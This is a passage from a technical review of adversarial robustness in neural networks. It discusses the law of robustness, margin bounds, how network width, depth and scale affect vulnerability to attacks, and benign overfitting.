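Large weights must therefore either cancel exactly or make the function steep. For example, $1{,}000{,}001\max(0, x) - 1{,}000{,}000\max(0, x)$ has huge weights but equals $\max(0, x)$, so the merged fold has strength 1. If we move the second fold to $x = 0.001$, the slope between the folds is 1,000,001 because the weights no longer cancel there. Bounding the strength of each fold thus gives a bounded set of parameters for all functions with Lipschitz constant $L$. A finite grid can cover this set, and the rest of the proof works much as before.

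The bound depends on the number of distinct folds, so adding copies of existing units doesn't weaken it. The argument doesn't work for smooth activations, because the function $(\sigma(x + \eta) - \sigma(x))/\eta$ can stay smooth as $\eta$ approaches zero even though its output weights, $1/\eta$ and $-1/\eta$, grow without limit. For these activations, the conjecture remains open except at very small widths.

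### Data with heavier tails

Some common distributions don't satisfy isoperimetry. One example is a product of Laplace distributions, in which each coordinate's density falls off like $e^{-|x|}$, more slowly than a Gaussian. It is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extended the law to such data in November 2026. The proof assumes only that a smooth function's deviations from its average become exponentially rare:

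$$\Pr\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt d\,t}{\sqrt c\,L}\right).$$

The full bound holds only for moderately large models. Peter's measure of model size, $Q$, is the parameter count $p$ times a logarithm whose value is at least 3.9, plus a term for the allowed probability of failure. The theorem requires $Q \le 61n$, which limits $p$ to at most about 16 parameters per example. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this is fewer than 800,000 parameters.

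For much larger models, the guaranteed Lipschitz constant falls to order $n\sqrt d/Q$. If we omit the same constants as in the table, the bound reaches 1 at a $Q$ of about 22 million instead of 154 million. Peter proves that such a loss is unavoidable for some Laplace data, but the counterexample requires a $Q$ of more than 268 million times $n$. No one yet knows whether the original bound holds for models between these two limits, which include most modern image classifiers.

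For general log-concave data, the best published concentration result lowers the bound by a further factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$. An October 2026 proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture removes this factor.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the concentration assumption and covers all bounded data. Peter summarises its two lower bounds as order $\sqrt{n/p}$ and $n^{1/d}$. The first is below 1 whenever a model has more parameters than examples, and the second is only 1.004 for a dataset of CIFAR-10's size. The factor of $d$ in the original law therefore depends heavily on how concentrated the data are.

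### From a smooth score to a distant boundary

A smooth fit keeps the boundary away from the training data because the Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the margin. It gives no upper bound, so a steep fit can also have a boundary far from the data. For example, the score $\tanh(100x_1)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 100, but its boundary is at distance 1 from inputs with $x_1 = \pm 1$. The law therefore shows that small models need steep scores to fit noisy labels, but not that their boundaries are close to the data.

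Von Berg and colleagues address this gap with a theorem about class stability, the average margin. They consider a finite set $\mathcal F$ of two-class classifiers and define $p = \log|\mathcal F|$. This setting covers networks whose weights have limited precision. For example, a million 8-bit weights can take $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ combinations of values, so $p$ is at most about 5.5 million.

The theorem requires bounded, isoperimetric data on a connected input space, at least as large a $p$ as there are examples, and one of the two class regions to include its boundary. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier in $\mathcal F$ achieves on the data distribution. This must be at least $\epsilon$, because of label noise or because the classifiers are not flexible enough. If $n$ is large enough relative to $1/\epsilon^2$, then with high probability every classifier with a training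 error of at most $R^* - \epsilon$ has class stability

$$S(f) < \max\left\{\frac{3K}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\;\; \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\epsilon}}\right\},$$

where $K$ is a constant. The second term is of order $1/\sqrt d$ and matters only when $p$ is close to $n$. The average margin is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, and a margin of order 1 requires $p$ to be of order $nd$.

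For CIFAR-10's size and $p$ = 1.5 million, the limit is about 0.1 if we ignore the constants, or 1.4 in ordinary pixel units. A ResNet-50 has about 24 million parameters, which raises the limit to about 5.5 in pixel units. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary of a normally trained ResNet-50 is only slightly more than 0.1 from a typical image, roughly a fiftieth of that limit. The factor $3K/\epsilon$ and a lower effective dimension would probably both raise the limit further. A shortage of parameters is therefore unlikely to explain why that network is so easy to fool.

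The result for infinitely many classifiers is weaker. Two networks with almost the same parameters can give opposite answers. For example, the scores $0.001\tanh x$ and $-0.001\tanh x$ have opposite signs at every $x \neq 0$. A grid of parameter values therefore no longer approximates all the classifiers. Von Berg and colleagues instead bound the average of $|g(x)|/L$, where $g$ is the score and $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. This ratio can be much smaller than the margin.

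### Enough parameters are not a guarantee

Under their assumptions, these theorems show that a smooth or stable fit to noisy data requires many parameters, but not that having many parameters guarantees such a fit. The bump construction shows that a smooth fit exists with about $nd$ parameters, but training may find a much steeper one. For example, the networks that Vardi and colleagues trained were about as easy to fool with 8,000 hidden units as with 100.

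Shmalo saw a similar gap in a small experiment with 192 random examples in 24 dimensions, using a training penalty that favours smooth functions. Increasing the width from 24 to 384 units reduced the measured Lipschitz constant only from 5.5 to 4.8, while $\sqrt{n/m}$ fell from 2.8 to 0.7. The experiment can't show whether training failed to find a smoother fit or none existed at that size.

Robustness also depends on the type of model. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which train only the output weights and leave the hidden units random. By the sensitivity measure they use, these models are not robust however many parameters they have. Some models of lazy training, however, become robust once $p$ reaches about $nd$. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether ordinary gradient descent favours stable classifiers.

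These theorems limit the score's slope or the boundary's average distance from the data, and neither determines how the boundary bends. As the earlier wave examples showed, a boundary can become sharply curved while its margins hardly change. Shmalo's bound on fold strength comes closest to describing shape, because it implies that a smooth fit to noisy labels needs many weak folds. But the fold strength $\alpha_j$ measures a change in the score's gradient, and the angle by which the boundary folds also depends on the length of that gradient. Where the gradient is very small, even a weak fold can bend the boundary sharply.

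### What the law implies for test data

The proof of the law also gives a bound on overfitting. For a loss that changes no faster than the model's output, Bubeck and Sellke show that the average losses on training and new data differ by at most about $L\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, plus terms that shrink as $n$ grows. On a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this difference would be at most about 0.1 for a model with 1.5 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1, even though the model has 30 parameters per image. A model this smooth therefore can't memorise much noise.

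Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied this question using the robust loss, the largest squared error within distance $\rho$ of an input. If a model has training error $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$ and Lipschitz constant $L$, its robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2 - \epsilon} + L\rho)^2$. Its robust loss on new data is at least $\sigma^2$, because no model can predict the noise in new labels. The difference between the two is therefore at least

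$$\epsilon - 2L\rho\sqrt{\sigma^2 - \epsilon} - L^2\rho^2.$$

In the earlier example with 5% of labels flipped, a perfect fit with $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$ has a robust training loss of at most 0.01 but a robust loss on new data of at least 0.19. Almost all of this gap comes from memorised noise, since it would still be at least 0.19 without any perturbation. A smooth fit to a wrong label also gives the wrong answer on nearby inputs. For $L = 10$ the formula is negative and gives no information.

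More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Their first bound, for arbitrary bounded data, has the same order as Wu and colleagues' $n^{1/d}$. Their second bound covers models with a low robust loss and depends on $\rho$, but it requires $\epsilon$ to exceed a multiple of $n^{-1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996, so the second bound is unlikely to apply. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, which they say enters only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry.

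## Are larger trained networks harder to fool?

In most experiments that vary size directly, larger networks are harder to fool, both after ordinary training and, with suitable settings, after adversarial training. Several papers nevertheless conclude that extra width, extra depth or overparametrisation makes networks less robust. Much of this conflict comes from label noise and from measures of robustness that don't track the distance to the decision boundary, and little of it comes from weak attacks.

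### Average margins at different widths

Von Berg and colleagues, whose theorem caps the average margin of networks with too few parameters, also measured average margins in trained networks. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. They stopped training each network once it classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. The eight-layer network of width 128 had not reached this accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 400 passes through the data, so they left it out.

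The 99% rule limits the experiment to networks that nearly fit their data. On CIFAR-10, the narrowest four-layer network already has about 445,000 parameters for 50,000 images, and the widest eight-layer network has about 36 million. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding many more parameters to a network that already has some to spare.

To estimate the margins, von Berg and colleagues ran several attacks on every test image. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that raise the loss while staying within a size limit. They tried limits from 0.01 to 2 and recorded the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, the average length of this perturbation increased with width for both fully connected and convolutional networks, levelling off in the widest ones. They found a similar increase on MNIST for networks with units that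 output only 0 or 1. Gradient-based attacks are less reliable on those networks because a step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

As with any attack, the recorded distances may be longer than the true margins. The upper limit of 2 causes the opposite error, because von Berg and colleagues recorded a distance of 2 whenever every attack failed. This happened for fewer than 10% of the images, mostly with the largest networks. They call their values conservative lower bounds, but the values are lower bounds only on the distances the same attacks would have found with a higher limit, not on the true margins.

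The limit of 2 lowers the figures mainly for wide networks, so it makes the observed trend look weaker. A more serious concern is that the attacks might find worse solutions on wide networks. However, von Berg and colleagues also measured the average score gap between the top two classes, divided by an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. This ratio, which doesn't depend on an attack, also increased with width.

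Networks compared at equal training accuracy also differ in training time, because narrow networks take longer to reach that accuracy. On MNIST, narrow eight-layer networks needed up to seven passes through the data, while the widest needed two. The average margin at first fell as width increased. Von Berg and colleagues suspected that the wider networks' shorter training caused this fall, since cross-entropy training can keep enlarging margins after a network has classified its examples correctly. When they trained every width for seven passes, the average margin rose with width over the whole range. It also rose among very wide networks, up to 16,384 units per layer, whose training times hardly differed. On CIFAR-10 the narrow networks presumably trained for longer too, which would have reduced the increase in margin with width.

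Von Berg and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on artificial Gaussian data with 784 coordinates and two linearly separated classes. When the data had low variance, the average margin rose with width and levelled off as before, but when the variance was high, the margin fell again in the widest networks. They suggest that high-variance data are not concentrated enough for their theorem to be very informative, and say that confirming this would require testing more widths and more complex datasets.

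That explanation seems doubtful, because raising the variance of Gaussian data only rescales them, which multiplies both the margins and the theorem's limit by the same factor. The reversal more likely comes from something that wasn't rescaled with the data, such as the learning rate or the attacks' limit of 2.

A large average margin also doesn't mean a network is accurate. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the average includes images they got wrong. A network that gave every image the same label would have an unlimited margin.

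The increase with width also does not appear in every experiment. Width made hardly any difference to the networks that Vardi and colleagues studied, which had one hidden layer and were trained on random data and for far longer. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

### Could the attacks have failed?

If attacks fail more often on large networks, those networks will look more robust than they are. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), Chen, Demetrio and colleagues suspected that such failures had caused the contradictions in earlier research, so they checked their attacks as well as their networks.

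The experiments used a convolutional network and a fully connected network trained on 3,000 MNIST images, and a ResNet trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, all without any defence. Each design had ten versions, ranging from too small to fit the training data to heavily overparametrised. PGD attacks on 1,000 test images used five perturbation sizes, up to 3.0 or 1.5 on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

With all three designs, the large networks made far fewer errors under attack than the small ones. Part of the difference arose because the large networks also misclassified fewer clean images, and each of those mistakes counts as an error at every perturbation size. But robustness kept improving at network sizes where extra parameters no longer reduced errors on clean images.

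The PGD settings leave it unclear how far the attack could move an image. According to the printed formula, each step changes every pixel by at most 0.001, so a hundred steps cover a Euclidean distance of at most 2.8 on MNIST, slightly less than the largest permitted perturbation of 3.0. If the program instead scaled each step to a Euclidean length of 0.001, as many Euclidean attacks do, the hundred steps would cover at most 0.1.

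Chen, Demetrio and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, which adapts its step sizes and includes an attack that uses no gradients, and found the same trends. They also ran six automatic checks for known faults in gradient-based attacks, and none found a problem. Failed attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the robustness of their larger networks.

Failed attacks are even less likely to explain the results of papers that report that overparametrisation reduces robustness. When an attack misses adversarial examples, the network looks more robust than it is, so failed attacks could make a large network look worse only by overstating the robustness of the small one.

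### Wider networks under adversarial training

The best-known evidence that widening can make networks easier to fool comes from adversarially trained networks. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that widening these networks made them more accurate on clean images, but attacks changed a larger share of their predictions.

They trained networks to minimise a sum of two terms:

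$$\mathcal L(x) + \lambda \max_{\lVert r\rVert \le \epsilon}\big[\mathcal L(x + r) - \mathcal L(x)\big].$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the second is the largest increase in that loss that a perturbation can cause. With $\lambda = 1$, this is adversarial training as defined earlier, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on resisting perturbations. Most of the experiments used TRADES, which replaces the increase in loss with a measure of how much the perturbation changes the predicted probabilities.

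An image counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly and no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. Wu and colleagues measured these two conditions separately. They called the share of images that meet the second condition "perturbation stability". The table shows their results for 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer.

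| Width factor | $\lambda$ | Correct on clean images | Answer unchanged by attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

With $\lambda$ fixed at 6, stability falls slightly as the network gets wider. It does not fall in the last three rows, which use the best $\lambda$ that Wu and colleagues found for each width. The widest network with $\lambda = 18$ is both more accurate and more stable than the narrowest one with $\lambda = 6$. Wider networks allow better trade-offs between accuracy and stability, but keeping $\lambda$ fixed as width grows favours clean accuracy.

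The drop in stability at $\lambda = 6$ also comes from images that the networks misclassify. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the share of images that were misclassified and kept the same answer under attack. This was 21.5% for the narrowest network and 13.1% for the widest. Among correctly classified images, 63% kept their answer in the narrowest network and 64% in the widest. The narrowest network appears more stable because it misclassifies more images and keeps those wrong answers under attack.

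The attack may exaggerate this effect. About 91% of the images that the narrowest network misclassified kept the same wrong label after the attack. Standard PGD raises the loss for the correct label, so if the network already misclassifies an image, PGD can simply make the network more confident in the wrong label.

The results for standard adversarial training ($\lambda = 1$) are less favourable to wide networks. The share of correctly classified images that survived the attack was 62% in the narrowest network and 59% in the widest. This may be because the extra images that a wide network classifies correctly are probably harder ones near the boundary. The widest network still had higher robust accuracy, at 50.1% against 48.0% for the narrowest.

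Wu and colleagues explain the lower stability with a theorem that bounds the gradient of the loss. For a network of width $m$ and depth $H$ in the lazy regime, where training barely moves the weights, the gradient is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$. They conclude that wide networks are more vulnerable, but an upper bound doesn't establish that the gradient actually grows with width.

They also measured slopes during training, which were generally larger in wider networks, but this did not make the wider networks easier to fool overall. By contrast, Gamba and colleagues, and Khromov and Singh, found that after ordinary training, slopes fall with width beyond the interpolation threshold. The two results may not conflict, because the training methods differ and the slope of a loss also depends on the scale of the scores.

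Wu and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ for wider networks. Their method does this automatically by keeping the ratio between the two terms of the training loss close to the value that works best for a small network. With this method and extra unlabelled images, doubling the width of a 28-layer network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.0% to 61.8%.

### Does depth make networks less robust?

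Zhu and colleagues tried to reconcile the conflicting results on size with a theory that covers a network's width, depth and initialisation. They also use the term "perturbation stability", but they define it as the average change in the scores when the input moves by a random amount within a set radius, estimated from the gradient, so a larger value is worse. This measures sensitivity to random noise and is weak evidence of the shortest distance to the boundary.

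For lazily trained ReLU networks with $L$ layers, $m$ units per hidden layer, $d$ inputs and one output, one of their upper bounds on this sensitivity per unit of radius is, up to a constant,

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\; e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}}.$$

As the width grows, the first term of the bound rises and then vanishes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that width makes underparametrised networks less robust and overparametrised ones more robust. But the first term peaks at a width of $m = L^3/2$, which is 500 units for ten layers and 4 for two. This peak is not the interpolation threshold, because the number of training examples doesn't appear in the bound.

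The bound above is for He initialisation, which gives each weight in a hidden layer a variance of $2/m$. The factor 2 makes up for the ReLU units that are switched off, so signals stay about the same size from one layer to the next. LeCun initialisation uses a variance of $1/m$, so each extra layer multiplies both the signal size and the bound by about 0.71. Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth makes networks more robust with LeCun initialisation and less robust with He initialisation.

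Before training, however, this difference is only a matter of scale. The networks have no biases, so multiplying all the weights in a layer by a constant multiplies the scores by that constant. Multiplying every weight of a ten-layer LeCun network by $\sqrt 2$ gives a He network whose scores are 32 times as large, but whose margins and answer at every input are the same. NTK initialisation, the third scheme that Zhu and colleagues consider, also differs only in scale.

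According to Zhu and colleagues' slides, the lazy-training result averages over the random starting weights. It therefore can't show that depth brings the boundary closer under one initialisation scheme and pushes it away under another. The initial scale could still have a separate effect later, because it influences how far training moves the weights.

Outside the lazy regime, a theorem bounds the sensitivity of networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights. If the weights start with a typical size of $1/m^c$, where $c$ is greater than 1.5, the sensitivity is at most about $n/m^{c + 1.5}$ for $n$ training examples. With $c = 2$, doubling the width divides this bound by about 11. But the theorem describes early training, when the scores are probably still small, and it requires a width much larger than $n^2$, which is 2.5 billion for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

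### When harmless overfitting becomes harmful

Models that fit noisy training data exactly can still predict new data well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Hao and Zhang (2024) proved in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that such models can be extremely vulnerable to adversarial attacks, even when the true relationship between inputs and outputs is robust to them.

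Their main theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than examples, where many parameter settings fit the data exactly. For the solution with the smallest parameter vector, error on clean inputs approaches zero as the number of examples grows, but error under a perturbation of any fixed size grows without limit.

For example, suppose inputs have one strong coordinate with variance 1 and 100,000 weak coordinates, each with variance 1/100,000. The true output is the strong coordinate, and the training outputs add noise with variance 0.1. The weak part of each input has length about 1 and is nearly perpendicular to the weak parts of the other inputs. A linear model can therefore fit the noise in each training output by adding a small multiple of that input's weak part to its parameter vector.

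With 1,000 examples, these additions sum to a vector of length about $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1} = 10$. The weak part of a new input is spread over 100,000 directions, so it hardly overlaps with this vector, and the additions increase the mean squared error by only about 0.001. But if an attacker moves the input by 0.1 along the vector, the prediction changes by 1, while the true output changes by at most 0.1.

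The model in this example is linear, so its decision boundary isn't curved. The extra parameters don't cause the harm either. If we use 200,000 weak coordinates with the same total variance, the clean error halves and the sensitivity to attacks stays the same. Hao and Zhang point out that without noise, the fitted parameter vector is a projection of the true one. It can't be longer than the true one, so the model is robust.

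They present their result as disproving a conjecture suggested by Bubeck and Sellke's work, that overparametrisation with benign overfitting also helps robustness. But the linear theorem agrees with the law of robustness. A linear model has about $d$ parameters, far fewer than the $nd$ that a smooth fit to noisy labels requires. For the example above, ignoring constant factors, the law's formula gives a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 1000} = 10$, which matches the model's.

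Hao and Zhang also extend their theorem to lazily trained networks with one hidden layer. These do have more than $nd$ parameters, because the theorem requires the width to be much larger than $d^2$ and $d$ to be much larger than $n$. The error under attack still grows without limit, so training doesn't produce a smooth fit even though the networks have enough parameters for one. The growth can be slow, though. In their worked example, the guaranteed growth is of order $n^{1/5}$, which is only about 9 for 50,000 examples.

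The linear model can also be fitted with ridge regression, which penalises long parameter vectors. If the variance of the inputs and the true parameters are spread over enough directions, no penalty strength solves the problem. A weak penalty leaves the model vulnerable, while a strong one makes its clean error much larger than that of the unpenalised fit.

Overfitting does not always have this effect. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy data and still come close to the lowest possible error on clean inputs and under moderate perturbations. Hao and Zhang regard the two results as consistent because the noise level is low in Chen, Cao and Gu's setting. The two papers also study different tasks. In regression, the error grows gradually as the output moves away from the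 true value, whereas a classifier makes an error only if the perturbation moves the input across the decision boundary.

### Scaling up

Larger image classifiers also resist many kinds of disturbance that no one has tailored to a particular network. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared networks ranging from ResNet-50 to DINOv2-G, a much larger vision model. It fitted the average success rate of the disturbances, in per cent, with the formula

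$$141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{number of parameters}).$$

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten therefore lowers the success rate by about 13 percentage points. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since the success rate would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters and be negative beyond that.

This average covers random perturbations, geometric masks, inserted objects, corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of objects. None of these is a search for the nearest boundary point, so the result is only indirect evidence about margins. The networks also differ in their training data and methods, which makes it hard to attribute the whole trend to size.

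Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, isolated size more carefully. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted the loss under attack with

$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants, two of which depend on image quality. Adding parameters lowers only the first term, so the benefit of size alone runs out unless the training set grows too.

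A bigger network is not always the better choice for a fixed amount of training computation. By using computation more efficiently, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network one third the size of the previous record holder that was about one percentage point more accurate under attack, with the same amount of training computation. They found that, with good artificial images, the best use of 100 times as much computation is a network about 13 times as large and a training set about 7 times as large.

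These networks are large, but many of them are not overparametrised. When trained on 100 million images, the smallest has 0.06 parameters per image and the largest has about three. In the experiments behind the scaling laws, the networks also saw almost every image only once, so they had little chance to memorise noise. The study shows that size helps adversarial training, but it doesn't test networks with far more parameters than they need. Its formula also includes only the total number of parameters, so it doesn't distinguish between depth and width.

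Their best network, trained on 300 million artificial images, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The previous record on this benchmark was 71%. The best networks classify nearly 100% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

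Part of the remaining gap comes from the benchmark. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimate that people would get only about 90% right on the benchmark, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer looks like its original class. One image of a horse had changed so much that people disagreed with the label "horse". To be marked correct on such an image, a network has to give a label that people disagree with.
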